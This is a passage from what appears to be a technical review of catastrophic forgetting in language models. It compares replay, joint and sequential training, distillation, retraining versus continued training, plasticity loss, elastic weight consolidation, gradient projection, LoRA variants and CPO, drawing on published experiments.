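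A refresh is fast if the damage lies in sharply curved directions. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the displacement in a direction of curvature $\mu$ by $1 - \alpha\mu$. With a step size of 0.01, 50 steps leave 0.5% of the displacement where the curvature is 10, but 95% where it is 0.1. The refresh removes the most harmful changes first and leaves most of the harmless ones, which may be necessary for performance on the other domains. Ding and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary gradient descent. Their RL runs used a different optimiser, so the proof does not establish how quickly those runs should recover.

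A refresh can also go on too long. When Ding and colleagues returned to code after the mathematics stage, the first steps improved code with little effect on mathematics, but longer training caused a clearer decline in mathematics. The method requires tests that show which domain has suffered, the old data for that domain, and regular checks on all the others. In a Phi model that learned mathematics and then QA, 45 refresh steps raised the mathematics score from 47.56 to 48.76, while QA fell by only 0.11. The mathematics score had earlier dropped by just 0.58 points, so this is a weaker test of recovery.

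### Developers' recipes

Developers of large models train on domains both together and in sequence, and often combine the two approaches. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese developer, describes several stages of RL for its M2 models, which have about 230 billion parameters. Every stage includes reasoning, coding, general tasks and agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Early stages put more weight on reasoning and general tasks, and later ones shift towards agent tasks and coding, with longer contexts and harder problems.

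MiniMax gives two reasons for this recipe. Training only on agent tasks could make the model forget general knowledge and reasoning, and training on one domain at a time could erode earlier gains. Both reasons are plausible, but MiniMax's account of the recipe includes no comparison between M2 and a version trained another way. Yang and colleagues' experiment supports the second reason for most orderings of the domains, though on a model with about a sixtieth as many weights.

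Mixing domains also creates a scheduling problem that hardly arises in small experiments. Some of MiniMax's tasks finish in seconds and others take hours. If the training system used whichever answers were ready first, the early batches would contain mostly short, easy tasks and the later ones mostly long, hard tasks, so training would be partly sequential despite the nominal mixture. If the system always waited for the oldest task, much of the hardware would sit idle. MiniMax compromises by letting the system take finished answers in any order, but only from a moving window that covers, for example, the oldest 30% of the queue.

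NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models follow a mainly sequential recipe called Cascade RL, which *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) introduced. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the following order after SFT:

1. Instruction following
2. A mixture of tool use, science and mathematics reasoning, and answer formats
3. Distillation of several specialised models into one
4. Human preferences
5. Long inputs
6. Competitive programming
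7. Software engineering with tools

Training on one domain at a time lets developers choose the context length, reward and amount of training separately for each stage. The resulting model can match specialist models, as Yang and colleagues found when they trained on logic, then mathematics, then science, but developers risk choosing a bad order. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports substantial improvements in the domains that its stages target, but a gain after each stage does not show how joint training with the same data and computation would have performed. Its recipe also uses a distillation stage, in addition to the order of training, to limit the loss of earlier skills.

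In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes an answer, and a teacher model gives a probability to each of its tokens. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the teacher's. With several domains, each question can have the specialist for its domain as the teacher $\pi_d$, and a typical loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{d=1}^{K} w_d\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_d(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

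This is still a weighted sum, so the domains can still conflict. But all the terms measure the same thing, so there is no need to combine a right-or-wrong reward in mathematics with a preference score in chat. The teacher also gives information about every token, whereas a reward for a correct answer gives little information about which part of the answer was good. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses mixed-domain RL too, and Cai and colleagues list it among recent multi-domain projects that often rely on complex pipelines or distillation.

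Distillation works best when specialists are clearly stronger than a joint model and one model has enough capacity to learn all their skills. Its main drawback is that developers must train the specialists first. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, training the four specialists took 1,950 steps in total, nearly twice as many as joint training, before distillation began.

Averaging the weights of separately trained models would avoid the distillation stage, but it worked poorly when Cai and colleagues tried it on Qwen. The averaged model scored 59.6 in mathematics but only 6.9 in chat, compared with 38.0 in chat for an ordinary mixture.

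## When to add the new domain: retraining from scratch or continuing

Joint training needs data from every domain at the start, but developers often get data for a new domain only after a model has finished training. They can then continue training the existing model or retrain from scratch on data from all the domains. If they have the new data earlier, they can also include it in the original training mixture or add it partway through training.

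### The cost of an update

Suppose a model has trained on 10 trillion tokens and its developer has 0.1 trillion tokens from a new domain. Retraining from scratch with one pass through all the data means reading 10.1 trillion tokens. If the developer continues from the existing model and old data makes up 20% of the new stage, the stage reads

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.2} = 0.125 \text{ trillion tokens},$$

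which is about 81 times less. Computation falls by roughly the same factor if the model's size stays the same. Even with 50% replay, the new stage would read only 0.2 trillion tokens, about 50 times less than full retraining.

Continuing saves compute only if the developer has already trained on the first 10 trillion tokens. If the new data is available before the first run, including it brings the total to 10.1 trillion tokens, slightly less than the 10.125 trillion for the two stages together. When to add a domain known in advance therefore depends mostly on which option produces the better model. If the domain becomes available after the first run, retraining has to produce a much better model to justify the extra compute.

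### Adding the domain from the start

In 2026, researchers compared early and late exposure to domain data by pretraining language models on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly general text. In some runs, a small domain dataset, repeated as often as necessary, made up between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens. The other runs left this dataset out. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the domain dataset. The datasets covered chemistry, music in symbolic notation and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. The main model had a billion weights, and others ranged from 300 million to 3 billion.

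A model with a 5% share sees the domain data about 33 times before fine-tuning begins. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers continued fine-tuning until the loss on unseen domain text stopped falling, and they tuned the learning rate for each kind of model. The late models' loss began to rise after about five passes, so more passes would not have helped them.

| Domain | Reduction in domain loss | Pretraining tokens saved | Gap to the larger model closed |
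|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

The third column shows how many times fewer pretraining tokens a model with early exposure needed to match the best result of late exposure. The last column shows how much of the gap early exposure closed between the 1-billion-weight model and a 3-billion-weight model that was trained on the domain only in fine-tuning. On proofs, the smaller model did better than the larger one. Early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on mathematics questions and 4 on music theory, and it reduced forgetting of general text during fine-tuning.

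The researchers tested replay only in the music domain, by adding 10% or 20% general text to fine-tuning. This slowed overfitting, but the model exposed to music late still did much worse than one exposed to it early and trained without replay. Music notation is very unlike web text, so the gap may be smaller in other domains.

The researchers attribute the advantage to reduced overfitting. During pretraining, the general text around the domain examples makes them harder to memorise. The model then starts fine-tuning with a lower domain loss and needs less further training.

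Adding a very small dataset early can work worse than adding it late. With 30 million tokens of music, the advantage of early exposure shrank as pretraining got longer. The model did better when the music was left out of the first 180 billion tokens and made up 1% of the last 20 billion. Both this schedule and a 0.1% share from the start repeat the music about seven times, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even when the music was added late.

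Early exposure saves money only if people use the model enough. Pretraining a model with a billion weights costs more than fine-tuning an existing one with 3 billion, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. The researchers estimate that the smaller model becomes cheaper overall after processing about a trillion tokens in use.

### Introducing the domain midway

Kotha and Liang split a single training run into two stages and varied how much of the new domain's data appeared in each, as well as the share of general text in the second stage. Their baseline used all the new data in the second stage, with no replay. The table shows how many times more new data the baseline would need to match each schedule's loss on the new domain.

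| New domain | Best schedule with replay only | Best schedule with replay and early exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instruction following | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Early exposure brought no further gain for code but more than doubled the benefit for instruction following. Early exposure and replay can partly substitute for each other. Once 75% of the code data appeared in the first stage, replay in the second no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Replay also helped much less in the other two domains once the first stage included some of the new data. The models were as small as those in the replay experiments, so the exact multiples may not carry over to larger runs.

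The learning-rate schedule made an even larger difference. The baseline kept the learning rate high until the last 10% of training, when it brought in the new data. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a model whose learning rate has already fallen, raises the rate again and discards the optimiser's running record of past gradients. To match the baseline, fine-tuning would have needed 9.92 times as much code data, 6.37 times as much mathematics data or 2.77 times as much instruction data. Part of the disadvantage of continuing therefore comes from how the first run ended. Kotha and Liang recommend that developers release a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls, and the optimiser's record with it.

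Many developers already introduce specialised data midway through training, in a stage called midtraining. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) pretrained models with 70 million to a billion weights on 128 billion tokens. In some runs they mixed in code, mathematics or other data partway through. They then fine-tuned all the models on a small dataset. The table shows the largest model's losses after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

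| Fine-tuning data | Midtraining data | New-domain loss | General-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | General text only | 2.174 | 3.075 |
| Python code | 20% code | 1.888 | 3.070 |
| Mathematics | General text only | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| Mathematics | 12% mathematics | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| Mathematics | 20% code | 0.927 | 3.158 |

Midtraining on mathematics improved the losses on both mathematics and general text when the model later learned mathematics. Midtraining on code helped slightly with mathematics but left the model a little worse at general text.

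Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a head start can reduce forgetting. If fine-tuning uses ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step size $\eta$, the old loss rises by at most

$$-\eta\sum_k g_{\text{old},k}^\top g_{\text{new},k} + C\eta\,\big(L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0)-L_{\text{new}}^*\big).$$

The sum runs over the fine-tuning steps, $C$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the old loss, $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $L_{\text{new}}^*$ is the lowest possible loss on the new domain. The first term depends on whether the two domains' gradients agree. The second comes from the curvature, which can raise the old loss by as much as $\tfrac12 C\eta^2\|g_{\text{new}}\|^2$ at each step. The same step lowers the new loss by at least $\tfrac12\eta\|g_{\text{new}}\|^2$, so the total damage from curvature is at most $C\eta$ times the total improvement on the new domain.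 If the model starts with half as much new-domain loss left to remove, the bound on this damage is also halved. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee less forgetting.

In the two smallest models, Liu and colleagues also compared training on 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards with switching entirely to code at 83 billion. After fine-tuning, the mixture had a lower loss on both code and general text. If both runs continued to 128 billion tokens, the mixture achieved this with half as much code (about 23 billion tokens, compared with about 45 billion for the late switch). It also started much earlier, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of mixing from that of timing. When the researchers varied both the share of code and when it was introduced, a large share worked well early in training, but late introduction required a smaller one. Increasing the share later did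 not make up for the delay.

### Continuing and retraining at equal compute

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of continued training with retraining from scratch. It uses 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. The continued models trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on a fixed number of tokens for each later month. With replay, half of each month's tokens came from that month and half from all earlier ones. The version that did best on older data combined replay with a peak learning rate that fell from month to month.

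The alternative was to train a new model from scratch roughly every two years on all the data available by then. Each of these seven models was trained on as many tokens as the smaller continued run had used by the same date. The table shows losses for models with 3 billion weights, as differences from the last retrained model's loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Total tokens | Older months | Current month |
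|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, no replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Continued, replay and falling learning rate | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Continued, replay and falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Seven retrainings | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

With 440 billion tokens, continuing with replay matched the retrained models on data from older months and beat them on data from current ones, while using 2.6 times less computation in total. Part of its lead on current months comes from more frequent updates, since a retrained model could be up to two years out of date.

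Retraining does better when each model is trained on the same number of tokens. On older months, the 220-billion-token continued run had a loss 0.028 higher than the retrained models, or about 2.8% higher perplexity. Continuing took less training overall because one run produced all the updates, while each retrained model started from scratch. A developer who needed only the 2024 model could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as were used in the continued run that matched the retrained series.

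No method beat retraining on every test. On 22 standard benchmarks, the last retrained model averaged 50.6% and the best continued model 50.1%. Li and colleagues also continued training the first month's model on all 113 later months at once. It scored 49.9%, so learning the months in sequence cannot be the whole reason for the shortfall. They suggest the starting model's bias towards 2013 data may be partly responsible. But the differences are small, and three repeated runs of one method varied by about 0.3 points.

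The best amount of replay also depended on the subject. Replay helped on documentation for NumPy, an old programming library, but hurt on PyTorch, a newer one, because much of the replayed text was written before PyTorch existed. All the months contain broadly similar web text, so this benchmark is a milder test than adding a completely new domain.

### Loss of plasticity

Continuing could make the new domain harder to learn if long training reduces a network's ability to learn. In 2024, Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues showed this decline in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, for image classification and reinforcement learning across many kinds of networks and learning algorithms. Only methods that kept adding random variation preserved the ability to learn. One was their continual backpropagation algorithm, which regularly resets a small fraction of little-used units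 to random values.

More recent work finds the same decline in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens each time. After each round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. At first, most models learned Vietnamese faster after more training on other languages. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, though this slowdown started later in larger models.

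They fitted the turning point with

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, excluding those that represent individual tokens, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights about 9 trillion tokens. The first figure is close to the point where Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made a billion-weight model worse after fine-tuning. Both are extrapolations well beyond the largest model in the experiment.

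Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that all three models they tested still lost plasticity under joint training, with all eight languages mixed throughout. The 27-million-weight model trained on 475 billion tokens before it became slower at learning Vietnamese than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in rotation. Retraining from scratch lets a model learn the new domain before it loses much plasticity, but the finished model may be no better prepared for the next update.

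The measured effect is also small. The largest model's learning improved by more than 1.5% before the decline began. The experiment compared each model only with its own earlier state, so a model past its turning point can still learn Vietnamese faster than a network with random weights. In a test of continued language-model pretraining, *FIRE* (2026) found that longer pretraining made later learning worse, but resetting all the weights gave no better result than continuing.

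Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the first stage of training affects the gains from the second. They ran more than 450 experiments on models with up to a billion weights, including further training on code and mathematics, and fitted the loss on the second-stage data with

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1} D_2^{-(\alpha_2-\alpha_3\log D_1)} + E,$$

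where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the numbers of tokens in the two stages and the other symbols are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the model a better start, but it also makes the loss fall more slowly as $D_2$ grows. Suppose $\alpha_2 = 0.2$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.005$. After a first stage of 10 billion tokens, ten times as much second-stage data cuts the reducible part of the loss by 18%. After a trillion tokens, it cuts it by only 13%. The same pattern appeared when 25% of the second-stage data was replay.

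With enough new data, a model trained from scratch should therefore overtake a reused one. Liew and Kato saw this when they enlarged a model from half a billion to a billion weights by copying its layers. The enlarged model was ahead at first, but a billion-weight model trained from scratch eventually did better with the same number of second-stage tokens. They did not show this crossover for a model that stays the same size and learns a new domain. A second stage of 0.1 trillion tokens after a first stage of 10 trillion is also far from dominating the training.

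Developers may be able to preserve some plasticity during the first training run. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights slightly during pretraining, led to larger gains from fine-tuning. The amount of weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss may therefore not be best for a model that will need updates.

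### Sutton's proposed cure

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the 2024 plasticity paper, believes that better algorithms could make both replay and retraining unnecessary. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton was founding a company to build AI that learns in real time.

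He proposes giving each weight its own step size, which the network would learn along with its task. Most step sizes would be tiny, so learning from a new example would leave most existing knowledge unchanged. The network would also keep adding random units and retain the useful ones, as in continual backpropagation.

The earlier two-weight example, in which only $x$ affects the old loss, shows why separate step sizes could work. If $x$ moves 1% as fast as $z$, training on the new domain alone ends near $(0.01, 0.99)$. The old loss is then about 0.0005, compared with 1.25 when both weights move equally fast. However, it is hard to learn which weights should move slowly, and separate step sizes can't make up for a lack of capacity.

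The only published evidence Sutton cites in the interview is the continual backpropagation paper, which addresses loss of plasticity rather than forgetting. He says his company hopes to combine the two parts in the next couple of years, so the claim is still a research goal. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, adds that developers could not simply apply the method to an existing model, because the network must learn its step sizes along with everything else. Even if the research succeeds, they would have to retrain from scratch once more to benefit from it.

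## Continual learning methods that do without old data

Developers sometimes cannot replay old data because it is lost, too large to process again, owned by another company, or private. A hospital, for example, may have to delete patient records after training. Marek and colleagues note that the developers of most open language models do not publish their pretraining data. Even a small saved sample can take up too much memory or represent the old domain poorly.

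A language model can generate text to replace the old data, but that text may not cover important skills. Other methods store something smaller than the data, such as an importance score for each weight or a set of directions that weight updates should avoid. Most of these methods still need to process some old examples before the data becomes unavailable.

### Penalising changes to important weights

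The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed as a way to slow learning on the weights that an old task depends on. It has three steps:

1. After training on domain A, save the weights $\theta_A^*$.
2. For each weight $i$, calculate the gradient of the log-probability of an answer on examples from A, square it and average over the examples. The result, $F_i$, measures how sensitive the model's answers are to that weight.
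3. Discard the examples and train on domain B with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2.$$

The penalty works like a set of springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. If the two datasets are independent, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B).$$

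The first term on the right is minus the new loss, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term therefore contains all the information from the old data, and training with its exact value would be equivalent to joint training. EWC replaces this term with a Gaussian centred on the old weights and treats each weight as independent of the others, so it keeps only the diagonal of the old loss's Hessian.

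In the earlier two-weight example, this approximation is exact. The old loss, $5x^2$, has a curvature of 10 in $x$ and 0 in $z$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty equals the old loss, and training ends at $(0, 1)$ with both losses at zero. A uniform penalty of $5(x^2+z^2)$ would also penalize changes in $z$, and the new loss would fall only from 0.5 to 0.35.

Suppose the old loss is $5(x-z)^2$. The two weights can then move together without raising it, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ solves both tasks. But the curvature in each weight taken separately is 10, so EWC applies the same uniform penalty and again leaves the new loss at 0.35. In a real network, where weights work in combination, EWC can penalize harmless changes and penalize harmful ones too little.

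Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on digit recognition with the pixels scrambled differently in each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and a uniform penalty kept it from learning new ones. EWC avoided both problems. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found much less forgetting with EWC, though new tasks were learned slightly more slowly.

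EWC has done worse on harder problems. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace part of the weakness to the importance scores. For the weights that feed the correct answer's logit, the score is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. This factor is 0.16 when $p$ is 60% but only 0.0001 when $p$ is 99%, so EWC protects an old task less when the model has learned it better.

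Part of this effect comes from using the training labels in the calculation. If the labels were drawn from the model's own predictions, the average factor would be $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 at 99% confidence, which is a hundred times larger but still small. When the model is confident, tiny weight changes barely affect the loss, but new training can move the weights far beyond the range where this holds.

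Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of all the logits when calculating importance, which makes the factor large for confident correct answers. This raised final accuracy from 11.4% to 66.2% on a set of 100 image classes learned in six stages. In a vision-language model that learned four tasks, average backward transfer improved from about −34 to −21 points, with almost no change in how well the model learned each new task. Forgetting was still severe, and accuracy on the first task fell from 67.7% to 33.6%.

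Results for language models are mixed. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), EWC reduced forgetting by about two thirds, as did Synaptic Intelligence, which rates each weight by how much it helped lower the loss during training. The paper's own method protects features extracted from the model's activations. On TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks, this method scored 53.9% overall, 1.5 points above EWC, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

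Developers who can't calculate weight importance on a released model's original data can use public data instead. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) does this for LoRA, with a penalty similar to EWC's. The penalty preserved about 4 percentage points more old-domain accuracy than LoRA alone, and it worked better when the substitute data was broader.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

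Gradient projection leaves the loss unchanged and corrects the update instead. In gradient episodic memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, the developer keeps a few examples from each old task and calculates the gradient $g_k$ of each task's loss on them. If the new gradient $g$ conflicts with any of these, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that does not, as *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) sets out:

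$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde g - g\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g^\top g_k \ge 0 \text{ for every old task } k.$$

With one old task, GEM's projection is the same as in gradient surgery, except that only the new task's gradient changes. GEM still needs old data, although it uses the stored examples only to check updates and does not train on them.

In the two-weight example, projection prevents further forgetting after the first step but does not reverse the forgetting that step causes. The old gradient is zero at $(0,0)$, so the first step is unconstrained and moves the weights to $(0.1, 0.1)$. There the new gradient is $(-0.8, -0.8)$ and the old one is $(1, 0)$. Projection removes the conflicting part and leaves $(0, -0.8)$, so $x$ stays at 0.1 while $z$ rises to 0.9. The new loss reaches zero and the old loss stops at 0.05, compared with 1.25 for plain training. Replay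 would reduce the old loss to zero because it also pushes $x$ back to 0.

### Confining updates to a subspace

Other methods choose the permitted directions before training begins. LoRA limits the number of directions through its rank, but nothing in the standard method keeps them away from those the old domain needs. Some variants add this protection. CLoRA penalises any overlap between the adapter and a fixed set of random directions. OPLoRA finds the strongest input and output directions of each original weight matrix, stored as the columns of $V$ and $U$, and removes them from the adapter:

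$$\theta_A' = \theta_A(I - VV^\top), \qquad \theta_B' = (I - UU^\top)\,\theta_B.$$

An input that lies entirely in the protected directions then produces no change in the layer's output, because $\theta_A' V = 0$.

Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT) applies a similar idea to the model's own weights. Red Hat, a software company that offers the method in its training library, reports in *OSFT explained* (2026) that a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model averaged 48.4% after learning TRACE's eight tasks with OSFT, compared with 23.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The recommended setting reserves about 70% of the model for existing abilities.

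This is a large gain, but the comparison does not include replay. Red Hat also says that adjusting the learning rate cannot fix forgetting, but Joshi and colleagues eliminated a 38.5-point loss by using a lower rate and smaller batches. A fair test would compare OSFT with fine-tuning whose settings were chosen just as carefully.

### Does LoRA forget less?

Many developers use ordinary LoRA to protect against forgetting, largely because of a 2024 paper by Biderman, Portes and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. After 20 billion tokens of Python, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on a coding test, and LoRA with a rank of 256 scored 22.4%. On tests of old abilities, full fine-tuning scored 54.5% and LoRA scored 61.7%.

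In mathematics, LoRA had little advantage. After long training on mathematical web pages, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored almost the same on old abilities (61.6% and 61.3%), but full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on a mathematics test and LoRA only 20.3%. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer a better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

A method that learns less is likely to forget less, so LoRA and full fine-tuning should be compared when they perform equally well on the new task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually still forgot less in that comparison. But some choices of learning rate and scaling made LoRA forget more, with almost no effect on its new-task accuracy.

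The researchers linked this forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the fine-tuned weight matrices that are nearly at right angles to all the directions of the original matrix. Shrinking these directions after training recovered much of the model's ability to predict pretraining text and only slightly reduced its performance on the new task, so the directions were a cause of the forgetting and not just a sign of it. When the researchers trained on several tasks in sequence, intruder dimensions accumulated and LoRA tended to forget earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did.

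Newer studies disagree about how large LoRA's advantage is, or whether it exists:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on a sequence of tasks. Forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was 5 points lower.
- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) matched the two methods for learning in a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a medical test, full fine-tuning lost 46.5% of the questions the model had previously answered correctly, and LoRA lost 50.4%. The results on three other tests were also close.
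- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few weights. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, though a variant called DoRA scored higher on the new task in 10 of 14 comparisons.

Marek and colleagues found that their model learned less and forgot more with LoRA, but they used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA is very sensitive to the learning rate. A poorly chosen rate could explain why LoRA learned so little, but it is less clear why it would make LoRA forget more.

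*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) offers a way to reconcile many of these results. When each method used the learning rate at which it learned best, as in Biderman and colleagues' work, the study reproduced their finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. When the learning rate was varied, full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less, and some full fine-tuning run always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The full fine-tuning runs used the same optimiser as pretraining, which the paper argues also reduces forgetting. LoRA can be a convenient way to limit change, but the evidence does not show that low rank protects old abilities better than a low learning rate does.

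### One adapter per domain

Developers can avoid interference between new domains by training a separate adapter for each and leaving the original model frozen. *EVAF* (2026) lists this approach of adding new capacity for each task and freezing the earlier weights as one of the three main remedies for forgetting, alongside replay and penalties. Training an adapter for law cannot damage one for medicine, because the two share no trainable weights. Adapters also take little storage. The rank-8 adapter described earlier has 0.4% as many weights as the matrix it modifies, so 100 of them would take up about 40% as much space as that matrix.

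The difficulty is choosing an adapter for each request. The user or a separate classifier may select one, but the classifier must learn to recognise each new domain without forgetting the others. Suppose the right adapter answers 80% of questions correctly and a wrong one 30%. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 30 = 75\%$, even though no adapter has forgotten anything.

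Kirkpatrick and colleagues faced this problem when they trained one network to play ten Atari games. Besides EWC, the network had a few adjustable weights for each game and a module that inferred which game was on the screen. Telling the network the correct game improved its score only modestly, so the module worked well. But Atari games look very different from one another, whereas a request to a language model may not clearly belong to one domain, or may require several, such as medicine and statistics. Also, what one adapter learns cannot help another, as with separate specialist models.

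### Protecting the weights that moved most

EWC requires extra gradient calculations and an importance score for every weight, which is inconvenient when a large model is spread across many processors. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), developed by Luo and colleagues for reinforcement learning, avoids the gradient calculations by using the distance each weight moved as a sign of its importance:

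1. Train on the first task in the ordinary way.
2. In each weight matrix, find the weights that changed most and add them to a protected set $S$.
3. Train on the next task with a penalty on changes to the protected weights, where $\tilde\theta$ is the checkpoint from the end of the previous task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k|.$$

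4. Add the weights that changed most on this task to $S$, and repeat.

Luo and colleagues show that divergence on the old task limits forgetting. For small changes, that divergence depends on the Fisher information, which EWC also uses. In a simplified model of training, they show that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher information times a coefficient $C_k$. If $C_k$ is similar for all weights, the weights that moved most are also the most important.

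They tested CPO on the five image-based reasoning tasks described earlier, using the 4-billion-weight model. The table compares it with GSPO, which had the best final average among RL algorithms without such protection, and with two variants of CPO.

| Method | Average, just after learning each task | Average, at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | −17.7 |
| CPO, random weights protected | 69.22 | 56.15 | −16.3 |
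| CPO, squared penalty | 69.68 | 57.36 | −15.4 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | −3.0 |

CPO almost eliminated forgetting with little loss of learning. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, so a weight's movement is useful evidence of its importance. The form of the penalty mattered just as much. A squared penalty barely pulls on a weight that has moved only slightly, so small changes to many weights can add up. An absolute-value penalty pulls equally hard however little a weight has moved, which keeps more weights close to their old values.

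Training with CPO raised the model's average on 11 other benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.3, whereas GSPO lowered it to 50.9. CPO's higher average again includes a loss on one benchmark. Its score on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4, below GSPO's 59.9.

How much a weight moves during training is also an incomplete guide to its importance, since a task may rely on weights that were already good enough and did not need to change. In Ding and colleagues' model, training on question answering could damage mathematics performance by changing neurons that mathematics training had barely altered. In their main comparison, Luo and colleagues compare CPO with SFT and other RL algorithms but not with replay or EWC, so the comparison does not establish whether CPO can replace old data when some is available.

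### A matched comparison with replay

Ma and colleagues compared several of these methods with replay under the same conditions. They used the same sequence of news, sentiment and data-extraction tasks as in their replay results for Mistral 7B, and trained one adapter with 512 new examples and 32 updates per task. Replay used 32 examples from each earlier task, and EWC used 32 examples to calculate the importance of each weight. The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs.

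| Method | News | Sentiment | Extraction | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 55.5 | 78.1 | 98.4 | −21.9 |
| EWC | 53.9 | 78.1 | 99.2 | −21.9 |
| Gradient projection | 68.8 | 77.3 | 100.0 | −15.6 |
| CLoRA | 50.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 | −17.6 |
| OPLoRA | 74.2 | 70.3 | 99.2 | −17.2 |
| 10% replay | 81.3 | 92.2 | 99.2 | −1.2 |

Replay was the only method that protected both earlier tasks. CLoRA preserved sentiment but not news, and OPLoRA did the reverse.

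Two runs are too few to rank the methods in between. CLoRA's backward transfer was −7.8 in one run and −27.3 in the other, while OPLoRA's was −24.2 and −10.2. Replay did better than every other method in both runs, at −3.1 and +0.8, so its advantage is much more reliable than any difference between the alternatives, at least for these tasks.

The EWC result is weak evidence of how well the method can work. In each run, EWC's final score on every earlier task was within two questions (out of 64) of the score from plain training, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to have much effect. Ma and colleagues set its strength in advance without tuning it. The adapter may also have been assigning high probability to its answers by the end of each task, which would have made the importance scores tiny, as Liu and Chang describe. *From Weights to Features* reports a two-thirds reduction, which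 shows that EWC can do much better in language models.

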